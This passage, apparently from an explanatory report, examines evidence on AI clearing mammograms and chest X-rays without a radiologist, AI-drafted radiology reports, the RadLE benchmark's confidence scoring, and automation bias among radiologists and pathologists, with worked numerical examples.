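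The 45 cancers are probably an undercount, since nobody could count those that both radiologists overlooked. The tag may also have made the radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram, compared with 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged mammograms when at least one of them used the AI viewer, compared with 0.23 when neither did. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer, so the difference could have another cause.

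### Counting the cancers that clearance would miss

An example with round numbers shows how to judge autonomous clearance. Suppose that a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 700 have breast cancer. The AI clears 60,000 mammograms, and 2% of the cancers are in that group. The number of women with cancer whom the programme would tell that their mammogram was normal, without any radiologist having looked, is

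700 × 0.02 = 14.

Radiologists would also have missed some of these 14 cancers. Cancers that AI scores as low risk are likely to be hard for people to see too. If radiologists would have found half of the 14, clearance causes 7 extra misses in the cleared group.

The other 686 cancers matter more, because they are in the 40,000 mammograms that radiologists still read. The table assumes that standard double reading finds 74% of all cancers and that radiologists with AI support find 80% of those 686. Both percentages are close to the sensitivities in MASAI.

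| | Standard double reading | AI support, all mammograms read | AI support, 60,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found among the 14 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Found among the 686 | 511 | 549 | 549 |
| Missed in total | 182 | 144 | 151 |

The programme that clears 60,000 mammograms without a radiologist reading them misses 31 fewer cancers than standard double reading, but 7 more than one with the same AI support in which radiologists still read every mammogram. A health minister who wants to know whether the new system would be better than the present one needs the first comparison. Companies that sell clearance have little reason to advertise the second, which shows how many more cancers are missed because mammograms go unread.

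A screening programme has to weigh finding those 7 cancers against the time it would take. In PRAIM, radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read a mammogram tagged as normal and 67 seconds to read any other. At those speeds, one radiologist would need 650 hours to read the 60,000 cleared mammograms, or about 93 hours for each of the 7 cancers. Reading the other 40,000 would take about 744 hours and find 549 cancers, or less than an hour and a half for each. A programme with plenty of radiologists might still decide to read everything, but one with a long waiting list could save more lives by using the 650 hours elsewhere.

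The result also depends on the assumption that 2% of cancers are in the cleared group. With the other assumptions unchanged, clearance would do better than standard double reading until that share reached about 7.5%. In PRAIM, it was 1.6%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past examinations, which estimated that AI could cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

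Both percentages leave out interval cancers, which are harder for software to detect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* measured how well Transpara's scores separate women with cancer from women without it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Version 1.7, the one used in MASAI, scored 0.949 for cancers found at screening and 0.908 once interval cancers were included. Version 2.1 scored 0.976 and 0.928. The true share of cancers in a cleared group is therefore likely to be higher than 1.6% or 2.7%, and it will change when the software is updated.

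### A trial of partly unread screening

The most direct test so far of letting AI clear mammograms without a radiologist took place in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) compared standard double reading with a method in which mammograms the AI rated low-risk counted as normal and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Both methods were applied in parallel to the same 31,301 women. The low-risk group had scores of 1 to 7 and made up about 70% of the examinations, according to Bahl (2026) in *Breast Imaging in Focus*.

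The AI method reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for double reading. However, it recalled 14.8% more women and failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. Bahl writes in a commentary that it passed, but the published abstract contradicts this. A programme can't recall a woman whose mammogram it has cleared, so the extra recalls must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with help from AI.

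The results also depended on the type of scan. With ordinary digital mammography, detection and recalls rose. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into thin slices, both stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports that the AI method missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. That is a difference of 43, but the published detection rates imply a gain of only about 30 cancers. ScreenPoint doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the detection rates are the safer guide. It also reports that 91% of the cancers the AI method missed had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers. This fits the worked example's assumption that many cancers in a cleared group are hard to see.

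In Córdoba, every woman also had standard double reading, so none of them depended on the AI alone. This made the trial safer and allowed a fair comparison of the two methods. But the design leaves open how radiologists would behave if they knew that nobody was reading the other 70%. The trial also compared clearance plus AI support with no AI at all, as in the first comparison in the example, so it can't isolate any harm from clearance alone.

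All of these studies took place in programmes with two readers, unlike most in the United States. Mitchell Katz has proposed that radiologists in New York read only the mammograms AI calls abnormal, and the German third-reader study allows a rough comparison of that plan with a single reader. Of the 115 cancers in that study, the average radiologist working alone found 88. Transpara gave its top score to only 8% of all the mammograms, but these included 102 of the cancers. On these figures, Katz's plan would miss 13 cancers and a single radiologist 27. One screening unit is far too small a basis for changing practice in New York, and the 13 include the four triple-negative cancers. Still, the figures cast doubt on Suhail's prediction that AI-only reading would immediately harm patients, at least compared with reading by one radiologist.

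### Vara's certificate and the decisions left to each country

In September 2026, Vara announced that it had received the first European certificate for autonomous clearance by breast screening software. The certificate is a CE mark, which a company needs to sell a medical device in the European Union. It allows Vara's software to report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it, if the software classifies the mammogram as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read every other mammogram.

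Vara's certificate covers only organised screening, not a woman who sees her doctor about a lump (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Transpara has no such approval. ScreenPoint describes autonomous use of Transpara as investigational and outside both its European certificate and its US clearance.

Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for the certificate, but Constantin points out that the study tested a different way of using the software, because radiologists still read every mammogram. PRAIM supports the claim that the group tagged as normal contains few detectable cancers, but its results for unread mammograms are simulated. Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system that returns a site to full human reading if performance moves outside set limits.

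A CE mark allows Vara to sell the product but doesn't oblige any screening programme to use it. In a post about the certificate, Vara acknowledges that programmes will not adopt autonomous clearance immediately and that some national guidelines don't yet permit it. In Germany, where Vara is based, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, so the country would have to change its rules before adopting autonomous clearance.

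A country that wants to allow clearance also has to set a threshold for it. Clearing more mammograms saves more time but leaves more cancers in the unread group. The country must also decide whether one or two radiologists read the rest, because the certificate doesn't specify this. Eisemann and colleagues also call for guidelines on when AI may replace double reading, after an assessment of the risks, benefits and legal consequences. Murphy reports in *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* that the Córdoba researchers want programmes to check image quality automatically and keep monitoring the AI's performance. Otherwise, a blurred or badly positioned image might go unnoticed, because no radiologist would open it.

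## Deciding when AI can report other scans alone

Breast screening looks for one disease, so software can clear a mammogram by ruling out that disease. Doctors order most other scans without knowing what they might show. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* gives the example of a patient with unexplained weight loss who has a CT scan of the abdomen. Hundreds of diagnoses are possible, and the patient's doctor counts on the radiologist to notice any of them, but a program that rules out pancreatic cancer has checked for only one.

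Checking for diabetic eye disease is another narrow task. The FDA has cleared LumineticsCore to do it without a doctor. According to Healthcare in Europe, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises a repeat examination in 12 months. An abdominal CT doesn't have such a short list of possible answers.

A radiologist also uses information from outside the image. A white patch on a lung suggests pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a cough. If the same patch was there two years ago, it is more likely to be a scar. Software that receives only today's image can't make that distinction.

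### Chest X-rays that software clears as normal

Chest X-rays are the most common diagnostic X-ray examination, and many are normal, so they are an obvious candidate for clearance by AI alone. ChestLink, which the Lithuanian company Oxipit launched in 2022, has a CE mark for this use. The imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

ChestLink reports an X-ray only when it has high confidence that the X-ray shows nothing abnormal. According to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*, it removes those X-rays from the radiologists' worklist. Before a hospital switches ChestLink on, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's past X-rays and reports to estimate how many it could clear. Oxipit says this is usually 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

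A retrospective study at four Danish hospitals found a smaller share. This table uses the results for 1,529 patients given in Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by ChestLink | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Left for a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
| Total | 1,100 | 429 | 1,529 |

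ChestLink's sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. But its specificity was only 28%, compared with 91.8%, because it left most of the normal X-rays for a radiologist. Andersen, one of the Danish researchers, and his colleagues call the comparison of accuracy "not meaningful". Radiologists have to balance missed disease against false alarms, while ChestLink's developers tuned it only to avoid missing disease. The 72.3% figure probably also underestimates the radiologists' sensitivity, because these hospitals don't routinely report trivial findings, which made up 64% of the abnormalities missing from the reports.

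The AI correctly cleared 120 X-rays, 7.8% of the total. One in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, mainly because 72% of all the patients had an abnormal X-ray. Only one of the ten abnormal X-rays it missed was critical, and it showed a faint sign of pneumonia.

If only 100 of 1,000 X-rays were abnormal and ChestLink performed at the same rates, it would clear about 252 normal X-rays and miss one that was abnormal. The Danish results support the same conclusion, since ChestLink correctly cleared 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays.

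### Eleven studies of clearance

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Only two of the studies were prospective. The reviewers calculated a combined sensitivity of 97.8% and concluded that such systems are ready for clinical practice, but they rated the certainty of the evidence as low because five of the studies had a high risk of bias and the results varied widely.

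According to the review, the software cleared between 15% and 99.8% of X-rays, depending on the study. The lower end should be about 8.5%, which is the share of all X-rays that ChestLink cleared in the Danish study. The review lists that study at 28%, which is the share of normal X-rays cleared. The upper end comes from a study of about a million X-rays in India, of which only 0.3% were abnormal. The software missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal X-rays, or a third.

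Several of the review's own authors wrote the largest prospective study, which was done in Moscow. Software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 screening X-rays, and about one in 1,100 of those cleared was abnormal. The review's table for this study shows no false alarms, which would mean that every X-ray left for a radiologist was abnormal. Vasilev and colleagues had to reconstruct most of their tables from published percentages, and this perfect result probably comes from that reconstruction rather than from the software's performance.

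The type of patient explained most of the variation between studies. Combined sensitivity was 99.9% in the general population and 96.2% in hospitals. A clinic that does routine health checks therefore has a much better case for clearance than an emergency department.

### Chest X-ray reports written by AI

When AI only clears normal X-rays, a radiologist still has to report every abnormal one. Software that writes full reports could in principle handle those too, but it would have to describe what is wrong. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a South Korean study of KARA-CXR, a model trained on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports. Seven chest radiologists judged both the model's reports and ones written by radiologists.

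| | AI-written reports | Radiologist-written reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as written or with minor changes | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Acceptable as written | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Sensitivity for abnormalities needing follow-up | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| Specificity | 81.0% | 93.6% |

The first row shows no real difference, but it assumes a radiologist will make minor changes. Nobody would make them if the AI reported alone, so the second row is the relevant one here. The AI did clearly worse on that measure, although the judges, who were radiologists themselves, also wanted changes to almost a quarter of the radiologists' reports. The AI's reports caught more disease but also raised more false alarms. Most of the judges said the AI's reports weren't yet reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

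These results apply to one model, and others differ greatly. According to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, compared four report-writing models and found that the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%. The share with hallucinations, which she defines as statements about something not in the model's input, ranged from 5% to 55%. A typical hallucination is a comparison with an earlier scan that the patient never had.

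Mosaic Clinical Technologies' November 2026 press release, *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, reports results for 50 conditions on 237,905 past CT and X-ray examinations. On average, the company's models detected about 40% more expert-confirmed findings than the original reports contained. That figure doesn't subtract findings the AI left out, though the company says preliminary rates of serious error were no higher than the radiologists'. Radiologists still edit and sign every draft.

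US regulators have so far treated such software as an aid to radiologists. In June 2026, the FDA gave Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, a designation meant to speed up its review (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation does not permit the company to sell it. In September, the agency cleared a chest X-ray program built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, but only to help detect and locate abnormalities (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026).

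### AI as the first reader in Japan

Japan screens for lung cancer with chest X-rays, and two physicians read each one. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could replace the first physician. They used 1,847 past examinations in which double reading had raised suspicion of lung cancer, with the expert second reader's finding as the reference standard. The first readers had found 59.3% of the lesions, and three AI models found 62.5% to 77.3%. Some of the researchers work for LPIXEL, the company that makes all three models.

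The software's disadvantage was that it raised more false alarms. On X-rays of healthy people, the models made 65 to 147 false marks per 1,000 examinations, while the first readers made 2. The comparison somewhat favours the readers, because the screening programme had already judged everyone in the healthy group normal. Even so, the software would give the second reader far more marks to dismiss.

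Access to earlier X-rays probably explains part of the gap. The physicians could compare the new image with an older one in 84% of examinations across the whole programme, but the software never could. Yoshida and colleagues note that false marks often come from scars and other harmless changes, which an older X-ray can help identify.

The study can't show whether AI would find cancers that both physicians missed, because it included only lesions that the second reader had seen. It also supports only a limited change, since an expert would still read every X-ray.

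### The RSNA debate

Two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated full autonomy for AI at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in December 2025. Saurabh Jha argued for it. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Jha compared the chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and doctors use without a pathologist checking it. Jha said that hospitals now use chest X-rays mainly as data points for managing known disease or to confirm that a tube is in the right place.

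For bedside X-rays, he proposed a report with three parts: the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs hold more or less air than before, and whether there is a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). Klenske adds his argument that AI serves little purpose if a radiologist has to check every X-ray anyway.

Warren Gefter replied that current software is not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough, citing an AI report that described an artificial hip on a chest X-ray. He also argued that AI lacks the understanding of context that complex cases require, and that autonomous use would need continuous monitoring methods that don't yet exist. He accepted autonomy for narrow tasks, such as identifying normal X-rays or screening for tuberculosis where there are few doctors.

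The comparison with blood counts works only when the question is narrow. A blood analyser measures specified quantities, and a laboratory can test it with a sample of known values. Jha's three-part report is similar for an intensive care patient who has daily X-rays. But an X-ray taken to check a feeding tube may also show an early lung cancer, and his report would leave that out. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether doctors still expect a chest X-ray to reveal something they weren't looking for, as a family doctor does when sending a patient with a long-lasting cough.

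The organisers asked Hong to judge the debate, but she didn't pick a winner. She said autonomy would require clear legal rules and software that never hallucinates and gives consistent results. Requiring no hallucinations at all is stricter than the standard hospitals apply to radiologists. In an informal RSNA poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha, but the poll reflects only the views of those who chose to answer.

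AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports the professional bodies' earlier concern that scanners and settings vary between hospitals and that software often performs poorly on new groups of patients. A result from SimonMed (2026), a large American imaging provider, supports this. It took a report-writing model trained on more than 5 million chest X-rays and trained it further on over 150,000 examinations from its own clinics. The original model missed more than a third of lung nodules. The extra training raised its sensitivity for them from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity.

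Gefter suggested a compromise in which AI reports the findings it is highly certain about and passes the rest to a radiologist. This works only if the software's certainty is a good predictor of whether it is right.

### General-purpose models and RadLE

Patients already send their scans to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which weren't built for radiology. In *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation*, Alarifi, Aloufi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.2 mammograms from 100 women who later had a biopsy. It flagged 58 of the 61 women with cancer, but also 35 of the 39 without. A program that flagged everyone would have scored about as well. ChatGPT-5.2 named the correct breast for only 60.7% of the women with cancer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

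*ABRA* (2026) tested AI models' ability to operate a radiology viewer separately from their ability to read the scan. Ten models scored between 0.69 and 1.00 out of 1 for marking a finding when the test gave them the correct one to record. When they had to find the lesion themselves, the highest score was 0.25 and four models scored zero.

General-purpose models have improved quickly on harder diagnostic questions. In September 2025, researchers at Ashoka University in India released a test of 50 difficult CT, MRI and X-ray cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and the best model 30% (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025, *Radiology’s Last Exam (RadLE)*). Two months later, a new Google model scored 51% through its public website and averaged 57% over three further runs (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's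 Last Exam (RadLE)*).

The second version, RadLE 2.0, came out in mid-2026 and tested 16 models on 200 cases. It measures confidence as well as accuracy. Models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. With high confidence, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, while "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum total is 2,000 points.

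The table shows how this works for two imaginary models that read the same three scans. Both give every diagnosis at the highest confidence.

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Correct, +10 | Correct, +10 | Wrong, −10 | 2 of 3 | 10 |
| Model B | Correct, +10 | Correct, +10 | "I don't know", 0 | 2 of 3 | 20 |

Both models diagnosed two scans correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would give them the same score. The third patient would be much better off with Model B, because a doctor would know that the scan still needed a diagnosis.

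Radiologists scored 988.7 points on RadLE 2.0, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap in accuracy was small, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro coming close to the radiologists, so the larger gap in points comes mostly from the models' overconfidence. The researchers found that several models would have scored much higher if they had guessed less. Models with downloadable weights and models built for medicine did especially badly because they answered nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

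Several newer general-purpose models have come out since then. Scores rose quickly on the first version, so the best models may already do better than the mid-2026 results show.

### Knowing when to hand over a scan

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. The hospital lets it report alone on the 700 it is most confident about and sends the other 300 to radiologists. If 90 of the errors are among those 300, only 10 wrong reports go out without a radiologist's review. If the AI is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, about 70 do. The AI's accuracy and the radiologists' workload are the same in both cases, but the second has seven times as many unreviewed errors.

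This is why a hospital shouldn't use accuracy to choose a model for partial autonomy. RadLE 2.0 has a separate handover score, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone and how well it passes on uncertain ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest handover score, although other models led on accuracy and total points.

Human experts can be overconfident too. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. Professionals were right about 37% of the time on difficult X-rays but remained very confident. Sending the hardest scans to a radiologist is therefore safer only if the radiologist reads those scans more accurately than the AI.

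### Shared mistakes on difficult cases

In a test published in *ClinEdge* in October 2026, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan gave seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 32 real cases, nearly all with images and most of them orthopaedic. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. The systems passed 47 of 224 attempts, or 21%, and all seven failed the same 11 cases. No system expressed any doubt about the cases it failed.

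Many failures occurred because the systems didn't search the whole image. One X-ray showed fractures in the thigh bone and the kneecap, but only two systems reported both. In another case, a 73-year-old woman had fallen three years after a knee replacement. Most systems diagnosed a fracture around the implant but disagreed about which bone it was in, and two recommended replacing the implant, which was unnecessary.

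Sharma and colleagues chose cases that they expected to defeat the systems, so the 79% failure rate is a poor guide to performance on everyday scans. They didn't test physicians on the same cases, and they may sell evaluations based on the benchmark. The instructions may also partly explain why the systems expressed no doubt. The systems received only the case description and any images, whereas RadLE explicitly included "I don't know" as an answer option. A hospital can easily add that option, but it would still have to test whether the system uses it on the scans it would otherwise get wrong.

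## Reviewing an AI finding or draft report without being misled by it

Having a radiologist review a scan with the AI's answer makes the patient safer only if the radiologist corrects that answer when it is wrong. If the radiologist agrees with a wrong answer, the mistake remains and now has a doctor's approval. The radiologist can also do harm by changing a correct answer.

### Automation bias and anchoring

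Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning.

Relying too heavily on AI leads to two kinds of error, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls commission and omission. In a commission error, the reviewer accepts something false, such as a mark on a healthy part of the lung. In an omission error, the reviewer overlooks something because the software didn't flag it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an omission error in which a radiologist in a busy screening session sees that the software has marked nothing, quickly signs the mammogram off as negative and misses a small cancer.

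Anchoring means giving too much weight to one piece of information, usually the first. For numerical estimates, researchers measure the influence of advice as

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's and *F* is the final one. Suppose a pathologist judges that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of the advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5.

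Moving halfway to the AI's estimate is reasonable if the two estimates are independent and about equally reliable. But if 20% was right, the pathologist's revised estimate is now wrongly above the 25% minimum for one kind of DNA test. The laboratory may then test a sample with too few tumour cells and report no mutation when there is one.

### The mammogram experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known measurement of automation bias in radiology. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next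 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists corrected. Even the very experienced ones corrected fewer than half.

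Diagnostic Imaging reports that the experiment had no comparison with reading without AI, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the advice caused. The radiologists might have misjudged some of those 12 mammograms on their own. They also miscategorized about one in five mammograms when the suggestion was right, so the task was evidently difficult.

### Missing what the software missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then reread them six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 healthy women for whom it had raised a false alarm.

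For the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI, or from about 10 cancers to five or six. Eye tracking showed that the readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with AI.

The false alarms had the opposite effect, raising specificity from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy mammogram that six of the ten readers would have recalled without AI and only two with it. The software had marked three areas but scored none of them above 35 out of 100 for suspicion. The low scores may have reassured readers who were already worried about something in the image.

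False alarms mislead less experienced readers more easily. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for bulges in the arteries on brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times both with and without AI. Experience may protect readers better against false alarms than against omissions, since Taib's readers were also experienced.

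Omissions may occur because the AI's marks draw attention away from the rest of the image. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that AI support raised radiologists' overall accuracy in a test with 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the radiologists spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the cancer is in a flagged area, but radiologists may miss a cancer elsewhere.

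Omissions are harder to catch when they are rare, because people searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears. This is known as the prevalence effect. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the Harvard professor Jeremy Wolfe applies it to breast screening, where he assumes that about 0.4% of women have cancer. Removing half of the mammograms from the radiologists' list would raise that share only to 0.8%.

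The AI's misses are even rarer. If 0.4% of women have cancer and the software misses a tenth of the cancers, a radiologist will encounter one missed cancer in every 2,500 mammograms. At 100 mammograms a day, that is one every five working weeks. On the other days, rechecking the unmarked mammograms finds nothing the software missed, so the radiologist has little reason to keep looking hard.

Reading times suggest that radiologists look less at X-rays that AI calls normal, the group where omissions occur. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time for X-rays it called normal from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds but saved no time on those with findings.

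### Two studies of pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. In 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert whose first estimate had been on the right side of the 25% threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. On average, the experts still did better with AI than without it.

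The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. A time limit on half of the images increased the AI's influence. It didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. People with more professional experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

The gains were larger in a trial of lung cancer diagnosis. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases both with and without AI, four weeks apart. With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the median time per diagnosis fell by 18.3%. Agreement among the pathologists also rose, from 0.55 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

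Across the 5,264 pairs of readings, pathologists made about 450 more correct diagnoses with AI. That figure is the number of mistakes AI helped them avoid minus any new ones it caused. A hospital could reasonably accept some new mistakes for a gain of this size, but it would still want to know what kind they were.

### Draft reports

A draft report makes agreement even easier, because the radiologist can sign it without writing anything. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), six trainee radiologists and two medical students reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays in three ways. They first typed reports in their own words, then filled in a blank template, and finally corrected a template that AI had filled in.

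| | Free text | Blank template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Agreement with expert panel (1 = perfect) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The template accounts for 51 of the 63 seconds saved, and a hospital could introduce one without AI. Accuracy improved only with AI, although practice could explain part of the improvement, since everyone used the three methods in the same order. The templates had no field for some problems, including pneumothorax and bone abnormalities. Readers looked less at the tops of the lungs when using the templates, so they may have been faster partly because they searched less of the image.

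Other studies of drafts also found faster or better reports:

- In a study included in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, AI drafts cut chest X-ray reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised sensitivity for several findings. Its corresponding author worked for the model's developer.
- In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts scored 4.36 for report quality, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist reviewed both sets before the hospital used them.
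- In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), drafts halved the average time to read and report a CT scan, from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. The study collected the radiologists' opinions of the drafts but didn't measure their accuracy.

The last result can't show whether the review was any good, because a radiologist who signed every draft unread would be faster still.

Products that mark abnormalities without drafting a report have had less encouraging results. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested four commercial products with five radiologists on X-rays from 1,200 patients, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. Three radiologists read faster and four felt more confident, but none of the products consistently improved accuracy. Several combinations of product and radiologist were less accurate for some findings because they produced more false alarms.

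### Why the results differ so much

The results differ partly because Rosbach's 7% is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, while the mammogram experiment's figures cover only cases with wrong advice. As a share of all 40 mammograms, the wrong ratings that followed wrong advice come to about 16% for very experienced radiologists and 24% for inexperienced ones. These figures still include mistakes that the radiologists would have made without any advice.

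The share of wrong advice also matters. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the advice was wrong, so bias could often cause harm and AI could help less often. Guo's trial used a real model that was usually right, and following a reliable model improves the average result.

How often reviewers accept AI errors also depends on the task and the display. A radiologist may easily reject a mark on a rib but struggle to reject a BI-RADS category that is one step too high. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's categories by one step so that the errors looked plausible. The radiologists followed about a third of these errors when they saw only the category. They followed about half as many when they also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay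 showing which areas had influenced the AI.

### Five hundred errors in 10,000 outputs

Suppose a hospital's software produces 10,000 outputs and gets 500 wrong. The table shows what would happen if reviewers caught errors at the rates in the mammogram experiment.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 |
| Inexperienced | 99 | 401 |
| Moderately experienced | 124 | 376 |
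| Very experienced | 228 | 272 |

Real catch rates could be lower or higher than these figures. They could be lower because only 5% of the outputs are wrong in the example, compared with 30% in the experiment, and reviewers who see fewer errors may be less suspicious of the software. They could be higher because some real errors are more obvious than the ones researchers plant, and because radiologists may take more care when a patient's treatment depends on the answer.

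The table also leaves out what reviewers do to the 9,500 correct outputs. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils, then review reduces the total number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

The very experienced reviewers remove 228 errors, so their review reduces the total number of errors only if they spoil fewer than 228 of the 9,500 correct outputs, or 2.4%. This limit gets stricter as the software improves, and would fall to about 0.5% if only 1% of outputs were wrong.

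In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category for 17.7% of the mammograms when they had been given the right one. At that rate, they would add nearly 1,700 errors to the example. But requiring an exact category match is a strict test, and some of those differences might not have changed a patient's care. The formula also counts every error equally, while a hospital might accept several unnecessary follow-up scans to find one missed cancer.

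### People and AI together against either alone

Two studies, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* and Khoobi's comparison of templates, report results for people alone, AI alone and both together. In the first, the AI read each mammogram before a radiologist made the final decision.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
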